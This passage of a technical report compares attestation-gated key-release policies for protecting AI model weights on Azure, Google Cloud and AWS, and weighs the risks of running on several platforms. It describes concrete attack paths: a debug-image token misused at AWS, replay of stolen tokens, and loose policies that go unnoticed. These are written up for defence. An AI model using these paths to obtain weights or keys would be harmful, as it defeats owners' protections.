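This rule does not cover a GPU, and Microsoft's sample token contains no claim about one. Azure's H100 machines are also whole VMs, not container instances. Microsoft's sample policies for whole VMs check the hardware type and Azure's compliance status, and one also checks the VM's identifier, but none checks which software is running. An owner who copied one of these policies would rely on Azure's access permissions to keep the wrong program from getting the key.

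#### Google Cloud

Google's rule applies to Confidential Space, which runs one container on a locked-down image. The workload presents its attestation token to Google's identity service, which checks the owner's rule and returns temporary credentials for an account that can use the key. Google's tutorial *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* uses this arrangement to protect one company's model from another company that runs it.

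Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives the syntax for each test. Combined, they make this rule:

```
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:<hash of container>"
&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
&& size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
&& assertion.hwmodel == "GCP_INTEL_TDX"
&& assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& assertion.dbgstat == "disabled-since-boot"
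&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
```

The second and third lines are needed because an operator can start an approved container with different commands or settings without changing its digest. Azure's policy hash also covers the container's configuration.

Only this rule, of the three, covers a GPU, through its last line, and the coverage is limited. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* warns that the GPU mode claim attests only to the driver, not to the whole device. Confidential Space also supports only a single H100.

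Google's two reference pages also spell two values differently. One gives the TDX value as "INTEL_TDX" and the debug value as "enable", while the other gives "GCP_INTEL_TDX" and "enabled". Somebody would soon notice a rule that required the wrong TDX value, because it would reject a valid machine. But a rule that rejected only "enable" would admit a debug image that reported "enabled", probably without anybody noticing.

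"STABLE" means Google still supports the image. Google Cloud can withdraw the label early if it finds a critical vulnerability, and from 1 April 2027 it will remove the label from every image after about six months. Requiring the label keeps old software away from the weights but sets a deadline for the owner's updates.

#### AWS

AWS KMS compares measurements with the key's policy directly. For a container packed into a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment inside an AWS machine, AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* needs only one condition:

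```
"kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "<hash of enclave image>"
```

The rule doesn't need a line for debugging because an enclave in debug mode reports its measurements as zeros, which can't match a real image. The rule also has no line for the chip. AWS's hypervisor signs the measurements, so "genuine hardware" here means that AWS vouches for the machine.

An owner who needs a GPU would use AWS's version for whole machines. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of an AWS talk, describes it as bringing enclave-like features to machines with GPUs and AI accelerators. The condition then has two lines:

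```
"kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4":  "<hash of boot code>"
"kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "<hash of boot command line>"
```

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists no GPU measurement, so KMS could release the key to a GPU machine without checking the GPU.

A rule moved between AWS's products for enclaves and whole machines may not work as intended, because the same register numbers have different meanings. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* defines PCR0 as the hash of the enclave's image, but on a whole machine PCR0 always has a constant value. PCR4 identifies the parent machine for an enclave and the boot code for a whole machine. Zeros in an enclave's registers indicate debugging, but AWS's sample policy for whole machines uses zeros as the approved value of PCR12.

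Either condition protects the key only if no other rule permits decryption. The default policy on a new KMS key lets the account grant permission to decrypt without attestation, and AWS recommends narrowing that policy.

### What has no counterpart

| Part of the rule | Azure | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| This container | Hash of the policy for the container and its settings | Container digest, plus tests for changed settings | Hash of the enclave image, or of a whole machine's boot code and command line |
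| Genuine hardware | AMD hardware and Azure's own baseline | Named CPU technology | AWS's signature |
| Debugging off | Hardware debug flag | Production version of Google's image | Non-zero enclave hash; no separate test on a whole machine |
| GPU protected | No claim in the sample token | Mode of one H100 | No measurement |

Azure's compliance status and Google's "STABLE" label have no equivalent elsewhere because each is the cloud's judgement of its own software. "Debugging off" appears in all three columns but refers to different things. None of these tests would detect a remote login tool that the owner left in the approved container.

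The GPU check is easier to move between clouds if the owner puts it inside the workload. The approved program can check the GPU's evidence itself and request the key only if the GPU passes. Any release policy that identifies the program then covers the GPU indirectly, though Microsoft's sample policies for whole VMs would first need a condition that checks the software. AWS does not document a protected GPU mode for the program to check.

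### Using a Google token at AWS

Instead of keeping a copy of the data key in every cloud, an owner can let a workload on one cloud use a key held in another. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, support for AWS tokens became generally available in March 2025. The process has five steps:

1. The owner registers Google's attestation service with AWS as an identity provider.
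2. The owner creates an AWS role that can use the key, with a trust policy that limits which tokens can assume the role.
3. The workload gets a token from Google in a special AWS format.
4. AWS checks the token against the trust policy and returns temporary credentials.
5. The workload uses the credentials to ask KMS to decrypt the data key.

The AWS format carries only some of Google's claims, as tags. They include the container's digest and the image's support labels, but not the debug status, changes to the container's settings or anything about a GPU. The eight-line rule therefore can't survive the trip. The sample trust policy from Google Cloud checks four things:

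```
audience              the address that the owner registered
swname                CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE
image digest          sha256:<hash of container>
support attributes    contains STABLE
```

It doesn't check the CPU technology, although Google's sample token has a tag for it. An owner who wants the "genuine hardware" part of the rule should add a line that checks this tag.

### The debug image that could get in

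Google also hired NCC Group to test this system, including its connections to Intel's verifier and to AWS. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) report that 34 person-days of work found no major vulnerabilities, only 12 issues that were low-severity or informational.

In their threat analysis, Pey and colleagues nevertheless found an attack that no existing control would stop if the owner's trust policy omits the line about "STABLE". The operator could start the approved container on Google's debug image, which allows remote login. The container's digest would still match, and `swname` would still be "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE", because Google gives production and debug images the same name. The operator could then log in, copy the token and use it to reach the owner's data on AWS.

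They describe this as a possible misconfiguration, not something they saw a customer do, but it would be an easy mistake to make. On Google Cloud, a rule that omits "STABLE" can still exclude debug images by checking `dbgstat`. The AWS format has no tag for `dbgstat`, so an owner who translated a sound Google rule line by line could lose the only test that excluded debug images. The mistake could also be left over from development. Debug images have no support labels, so Google Cloud tells customers to remove the support-label check while testing, and customers have to remember to restore it.

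Intel's tokens had a similar weakness during Google's preview. If the TDX check passed but the image check failed, Intel still issued a token, with a claim set to "GCE" instead of "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE". A policy that didn't check that claim would have accepted the wrong image. Intel said it would stop issuing these tokens after the preview.

A key-release policy that is too loose is hard to notice because it still releases the key to the right container. A team under pressure to get a model running on a second cloud will fix a policy that is too strict, because the key request fails on the first attempt. But the team may never discover that a policy is too loose unless it deliberately requests the key from a machine that should be refused.

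To test what a stolen token could do, the consultants also wrote workloads that leaked their tokens. They took one token to an outside computer and exchanged it for Google Cloud credentials that lasted about 51 minutes. They rated this as informational, since an approved workload shouldn't leak its token. But it shows a weakness that each cloud's own attested release doesn't have. Key Vault, and KMS when it receives a Nitro attestation document, encrypt their responses to a key that the attested machine holds, so a thief who copied the request couldn't read the response. A workload that reaches KMS with a Google token doesn't get that protection.

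### Why the other directions are harder

Azure Key Vault can in principle accept tokens from other verifiers. The verifier must support OpenID Connect, have a certificate that traces back to the certificate authority DigiCert, and put the machine's public key in a claim called `x-ms-runtime`. AWS's attestation documents use a different format, and their signatures trace back to AWS's own root certificate (*Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*). To use an Azure key from AWS, an owner would therefore need a verifier that checked AWS's document and issued a new token in Azure's format. A token issued by mistake could release the weights, so this verifier would need as much protection as the key service.

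### Keys held outside the cloud

An external key manager, such as Thales's, keeps the outer key with another company or on the owner's premises. In a customer statement that Microsoft published, a Thales security executive described using Thales's platform as the root of trust with Azure's Intel machines.

A key manager can check Google's tokens offline using a root certificate that changes only every ten years. Google's *Use Confidential Space with protected resources* gives developers a worked example for resources held outside any cloud. Google also recommends tying the token to the encrypted connection by including a value derived from that connection. The workload does this after the TLS handshake, when Sardar's team recommends attesting.

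The cloud's verifier still determines which machines get a token. If the key manager accepts Google's tokens, moving the key to Thales doesn't stop Google from issuing a token to the wrong machine.

### A key broker that the owner runs

The owner can avoid relying on the cloud's verification by running a key broker, a service that checks evidence and releases keys under one policy. Trustee includes one alongside its verifier. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar design from the company behind C8s. The model provider's broker runs in its own confidential VM and gives a customer's server the key only if the server proves it is running the approved image with the approved arguments.

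The hardware's attestation report covers the whole VM at launch, so Confidential AI found that two containers started later on the same machine had identical evidence. The company had to create a separate identity for each workload and bind it to the evidence. A key broker run by the owner of the weights therefore needs trusted software on each machine to identify the container requesting the key. Google and Azure provide such software in their own container services.

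The broker must also keep up with changes at each cloud. On Azure's AMD machines, for example, the hypervisor signs an identity block for each VM with a private Azure key. Anjuna's *Attestation configuration* shows how its broker stores hashes of the matching public keys. If Azure starts using a new key, a broker with an old list will reject valid VMs until someone updates the list.

The routes leave different parties in control:

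| Route | Who can refuse or delay a release | Who can redirect the key to the wrong machine |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in each cloud's key service | That cloud | That cloud, or anyone who can edit the policy |
| Google token used at AWS | Google and AWS, plus Intel if it issues the token | Google with a false token, AWS, or anyone who can edit the trust policy |
| External key manager | The key manager and the cloud's verifier | The key manager's administrators, or a cloud whose tokens it trusts |
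| Owner-run broker | The owner, the broker's host, the chipmakers | The owner's administrators, or a chipmaker that certifies a false key |

On every route, the cloud that runs the workload can also shut it down or cut its network connection. Using Intel's token instead of Google's makes redirection harder. Pey and colleagues judge that an attacker who took over Intel's service would also need an accomplice inside Google. An owner-run broker removes the cloud's verifier from the last column, but makes the owner's staff a more attractive target for bribery or theft.

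### What a self-built broker has to match

Cloud providers can fairly reply that holding keys safely is difficult and that they already do it well. Azure's Managed HSM keeps keys in tamper-resistant hardware certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government security standard. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* explains how customers can obtain cryptographic proof that the hardware generated and holds a key. AWS records the enclave's measurements in its audit log with each request to KMS, so an owner can later see which image requested the key.

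A broker on an ordinary server has none of this unless the owner builds or buys it. The broker also has to be available whenever a machine restarts. A model provider with servers in several regions would need copies of the broker, a safe way to synchronise their policies, and staff on call. If the owner uses one cloud and has no plans to leave, the native service is probably safer, because a mistake in home-made key software is more likely than a dishonest cloud provider.

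The hardware protects only the outer key. Once the service releases the data key, the security of the weights depends on the machine that received it. A certified vault whose policy admits debug images would release the key to an attacker. Owners can also combine the two approaches by running their own broker and storing its keys in certified hardware.

### A test on two clouds

A trial could settle most of this. A team would run one broker, with one written policy, for the same container on Azure's H100 machines with AMD processors and on Google's with Intel processors. The broker should release a test key on both clouds, and the team should publish every line of policy or code that differs between them. It should then try to get the key in ways that ought to fail:

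| Attempt | What a release would reveal |
|---|---|
| A different container on an approved machine | The policy identifies the machine but not the workload |
| The approved container with changed arguments | The policy ignores the container's settings |
| The approved container on a debug image or debug hardware | The translation lost a debug check |
| A GPU with protection off, or in its developer setting | The policy doesn't cover the GPU |
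| A valid token replayed from an outside computer | Anyone who steals a token can use it |
| A machine on an image that the owner has withdrawn | Withdrawing approval doesn't work |

The team should repeat these attempts with each cloud's native key service for comparison. It should also switch off one copy of the broker and measure how long this delays a legitimate restart.

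## What portability would change in decisions about who holds the weights

A developer whose broker passed that test could run its model on either cloud, and perhaps on customers' own servers. It would still have to decide how many of these platforms to approve, because each one adds a fallback if another fails but also another place for a thief to attack.

### What the developer has to decide

Encrypted weights can be stored on almost any disk, but a thief can keep a copy until somebody compromises the key service or breaks the cipher. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns of these "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. A model's developer can't recall a stolen copy. The risk matters a great deal for a model with dangerous capabilities, but little for one that cheaper models will soon overtake.

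Permission to decrypt needs stricter limits, because every site that has it holds the weights in readable form while the model runs. A policy that accepts any genuine chip also accepts any operator, since attestation doesn't show who runs the machine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. This incident is a reason to approve operators by name, although the sample is tiny and the secrets were in prompts, not weights.

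The developer must also choose where to keep the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the cloud's key service, a key service on the developer's own machine, and one that runs inside the TEE with the model. The cloud's service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt everything. They read RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as effectively requiring the third option, in which the TEE creates the key and never releases it, for the report's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5.

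That rule conflicts with portability, because a key that can't leave an AMD machine can't move to an Intel one. The developer could avoid this by having the first TEE verify the second one's evidence and re-encrypt the weights under a key created on the second machine. Each key would stay on the machine that created it, but the weights would be only as safe as the weaker of the two machines.

Using one key for every copy of the weights is risky. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with the same key, partly because weights are so large that they may exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. A developer could instead encrypt the weights separately for each platform, with a different data key for each. A key stolen from an AMD machine would then decrypt only the AMD copies. This would require hundreds of gigabytes of extra storage per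 platform, and it would not protect the weights if the thief could also download the AMD copies.

Finally, the developer needs a plan for a platform that turns out to be broken. The developer has to stop using the old software and also revoke its access to the key. Otherwise an attacker can start the flawed version again and use it to get the key, an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt.

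On a customer's premises these decisions fall to several organisations. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides them as follows:

| Party | Controls | Does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, guest image and key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, which data enter it and how long to keep them | Readable weights or their keys |
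| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, network and power | Readable weights, their keys or the VM's memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy and key service | Control of the host or VM, by default |

The key-release authority has the most sensitive role. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that this design doesn't stop.

### One platform or several

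| | One platform | Several, with separate policies | Several, under one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to steal the key | Break that platform | Break any of them | Break any of them, or the shared broker |
| A loose rule | Affects every site | Affects one cloud, but there are more rules to get wrong | Affects every site |
| A flaw that forces a shutdown | Stops the whole service | Stops part of it | Stops part of it |
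| Adding a cloud | Only if it has the same platform | A new policy in a new language | New evidence code and reference values |

A developer that can run on several platforms is also in a stronger position to negotiate prices. *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026) reports that Anthropic is spending more than $110 billion on AWS. A customer of that size has influence anyway, so smaller developers have more to gain from a credible threat to leave. They could also use whatever protected GPUs were free, which matters when a cloud offers them in only a few zones.

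A single policy that covers several platforms is still mostly a proposal. The confidential computing company OPAQUE released one such proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the developer signs the conditions under which a key broker may release the key, and can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

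OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers on Azure and Google Cloud. That suggests one policy can cover several vendors, though it doesn't show the same GPU workload moving between them. The public version offers weaker support because, according to Pogorelec, its 91 tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, and its demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program.

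### The arithmetic of adding platforms

Suppose each of three platforms has a 2 percent chance, over a year, of a breach that exposes the key. The figure is an assumption, not an estimate. If the breaches are independent of one another:

```
one approved platform            0.02          = 2%
any of three platforms           1 − 0.98³     ≈ 5.9%
two roots that must both fail    0.02 × 0.02   = 0.04%
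```

Using more suppliers can raise or lower the risk of theft, depending on how the developer combines them. A thief can attack the weakest one if the key service accepts evidence from any of three platforms. If every machine must instead satisfy two roots of trust, as Apple requires for some components, the thief has to defeat both.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the second idea to networks. This draft turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements, including that every link between sites pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker. Portability alone gives a developer the 5.9 percent arrangement, and getting to 0.04 percent takes extra engineering on every machine.

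The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Every confidential GPU machine that the big clouds rent out has an AMD or Intel CPU, so any three include at least two with CPUs from the same maker. All of them use NVIDIA's GPUs, firmware and driver. The developer's disk image and model server may also be the same on every machine.

AMD and NVIDIA also both rely on TSMC to manufacture their leading chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which creates a persistent opening for supply-chain attacks.

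A small change to the assumptions shows how much this matters. Keep each platform's total risk at 2 percent, but let 0.5 percentage points of it come from a fault that all the platforms share. Each then has about a 1.5 percent chance of a breach of its own:

```
any of three platforms           1 − 0.995 × 0.985³     ≈ 4.9%
two roots that must both fail    0.005 + 0.995 × 0.015² ≈ 0.52%
```

The chance that both roots fail is now 13 times higher, and almost all of that chance comes from the shared fault. The risk from accepting any of three platforms falls slightly because some breaches now coincide. A developer paying for a second root should therefore put most of its effort into finding out what the two roots have in common.

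The effects on keeping the service running are the opposite. Suppose each platform has a 10 percent chance a year of a flaw that forces the developer to suspend it. With one platform, that is also the chance of a complete outage. With three independent platforms, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 0.1 percent. If every machine needs two roots, a flaw in either can stop the service, and the chance rises to 19 percent.

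A developer can get much of the benefit of extra platforms with less of the risk by preparing them but leaving them switched off. The team would test the image and policy on a second cloud but withhold the keys there until an emergency. If two standby platforms were each active for 30 days a year, and risk were proportional to active time, the chance of a breach on any of the three platforms would be about 2.3 percent, compared with 5.9 percent if all three were active all year. The reduction in risk would be smaller if an attacker had already broken a standby platform and was waiting for the developer to enable it.

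### A CPU flaw announced on a Monday

Suppose researchers publish a flaw in AMD's processors that lets anyone who controls a host machine extract its attestation key and forge reports. AMD expects to have a fix in ten days.

A developer whose only approved platform is AMD on Azure has to choose between protecting the weights and keeping its service running. It can stop releasing keys, which prevents a forged machine from obtaining the weights. Servers that are already running can continue because they hold the weights in memory, but any that restart cannot load the weights again. If the flaw also lets the host read a VM's memory, the developer has to shut down the running servers too. Or it can keep releasing keys for ten days and risk that someone with access to a host has read the announcement and uses the flaw to obtain the weights.

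Now suppose the developer has also approved Intel machines on Google Cloud and in its own building, each with a separate policy. It blocks AMD on Azure and moves customers to the other two sites. The team then has the difficult job of searching each cloud's policies, under pressure, for every rule that still accepts AMD. For example, Google's sample policy for using an AWS key doesn't check the CPU technology. If the developer had copied it for another workload, AMD machines could still use that key. Somebody may also loosen an Intel rule by mistake while trying to get more machines running.

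With one policy and one broker, the team removes AMD from the approved list once, and every site stops releasing keys to AMD machines. This is the clearest security benefit of portability. But a mistake in that edit also takes effect everywhere. If the broker runs in a confidential VM on an AMD processor, the developer has to move the broker off AMD before relying on it.

In both cases with several platforms, the remaining sites need spare capacity for the extra work. If three sites each handle a third of the requests, they need 50 percent more hardware in total to survive the loss of one. A flaw in Intel's processors would take out two of the three and leave the AMD site with the full load. Preparing for that too would take twice the hardware in total, with enough for the full load at the AMD site and for half of it at each Intel site. Few developers would pay for that to protect a model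 they could do without for ten days.

When AMD's fix arrives, the developer has to require the new firmware version in its policy before it lets AMD machines back in. Otherwise an attacker could keep using an unpatched machine. The developer should also check the key service's log for keys released earlier to machines the developer doesn't recognise. A thief who knew about the flaw before Monday may already have the weights, and none of the three arrangements can undo that.

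If the flaw were in NVIDIA's GPU firmware instead, all three developers would be in much the same position. A second CPU maker or cloud wouldn't help, because every site would be using the affected GPUs.

### What developers are choosing

In early December 2026, AWS began offering closed models inside customers' data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced the service for Claude, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models will also be available through it. Customers provide the space and electricity, and AWS supplies and runs the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026).

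Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that the two companies are offering Claude on machines at customers' own sites. The models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with the more powerful Claude Fable available in a limited number of regions. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early customer. The machines use AWS's Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs, and a new version of AWS's Nitro system prevents both AWS and Anthropic from accessing customers' data. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, says Amazon credits Nitro as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude to run on customers' premises for the first time.

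Anthropic can use two families of AI chips and many new buildings while relying on one operator and one security system, so it does not need to reconcile AMD's evidence with Intel's. This is a serious argument against the need for portable attestation. In exchange, Anthropic depends more heavily on AWS. The attestation documents that AWS describes for whole machines contain no GPU measurement, so unless the new Nitro adds one, Anthropic has to trust AWS's account of the state of the accelerator that holds its weights.

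The Canadian developer Cohere took a different approach in September 2026, with an encrypted version of its hosted service, Model Vault. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* gives Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as examples of the underlying hardware and names Intel Trust Authority as the verifier. Intel's service does not appear to check AMD machines in production, so this choice may limit Cohere to Intel for now. Cohere also plans to publish its model-serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). That would help customers more than support for a second chipmaker would, since attestation alone doesn't show what a program does.

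Miller notes that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. It argues that the same protection can cover users' data and the weights, so stealing the model would require breaking the system that guards customers' conversations. Google plans to offer its confidential TPUs in selected customers' data centres.

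Most of the demand comes from customers worried about their own data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control and are turning to open models, which they can run themselves. Large banks asked Anthropic who would hold the data and the keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic responded by letting customers use their own keys and their own Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage for the activity records it uses to detect misuse. These records are much easier to spread over three clouds than weights are, because each customer's records can stay in one place and a breach there doesn't expose the model.

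### The case for keeping the best weights on few platforms

People who plan for attacks by governments mostly want fewer places to defend. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with minimal features, links that carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. Each of these requires knowing the system in great detail, which is hard when a cloud provider can change the hardware. RAND says such sites could be built now with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their software is fixed and their connections are limited.

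Thiergart and colleagues are similarly strict. They would keep systems that can read the most sensitive weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network in a single building. A developer may have several enclaves but can't connect them directly. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying the model would take too long even if the thief went undetected. At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days.

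This limit works with any chip, so it is more portable than anything based on attestation. It also wouldn't depend on a chipmaker's signing key staying secret. But it needs a building whose network the developer controls, which rules out ordinary cloud machines and most customers' premises.

Thiergart and colleagues also find today's accelerators inadequate for SL5. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's TEE to isolate their memory and verify code, and chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even if the host is compromised. They advise developers to negotiate such features years before the chips exist, but few developers could do that with one chipmaker, let alone three.

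Even a well-studied platform can fail, and if it is the only one, everything that depends on it fails too. Thiergart and colleagues partly share this concern. They want a diverse supply of critical components where feasible, and designs that keep the service available through more than one supplier. But they also repeat a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

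The most valuable weights seem better kept at one or two carefully studied sites, with a tested alternative switched off, than under a policy that accepts three clouds. A developer may earn more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, so that model has less need to run in many places. Portability would be most useful for smaller models that serve hospitals or banks. Losing such a model does less damage, its customers may insist on running it in their own buildings, and it can fit on the confidential GPUs that clouds already rent out.

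### What public authorities ask for

Official advice on confidential computing focuses more on verifying a machine than on moving workloads off it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* reports that, according to recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies, customers need open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols to verify a cloud independently. Both would also make switching clouds easier, because customers could calculate the expected measurements for a new cloud and reuse more of their existing verifiers.

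Sweden's data protection authority has published guidance on TEEs. CanaryBit's *How to deploy and attest Azure Intel TDX Confidential VMs* (2026) links to an article that calls the verifier the "linchpin" of processing data lawfully under the EU's privacy rules. CanaryBit sells a verifier, so it has an interest in that reading.

In the United States, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST published in May 2026, uses sample health data to demonstrate how to encrypt an AI model and release its key only after attestation. Knoll works at Intel, but the draft presents its prototype as one possible solution and doesn't endorse particular products. A regulator or government buyer could adopt the method without requiring Intel's chips.

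The EU's Data Act may help with the commercial side. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and to let customers take their data and other digital assets with them. This should cover encrypted weights and disk images, but it is much less clear whether it covers attestation. A developer could export its Azure key-release policy as a text file, but the policy would still require a compliance status that only Azure issues. The outer key may have to stay in Azure's hardware, but with envelope encryption the developer can encrypt the inner key again under a new outer key held elsewhere.
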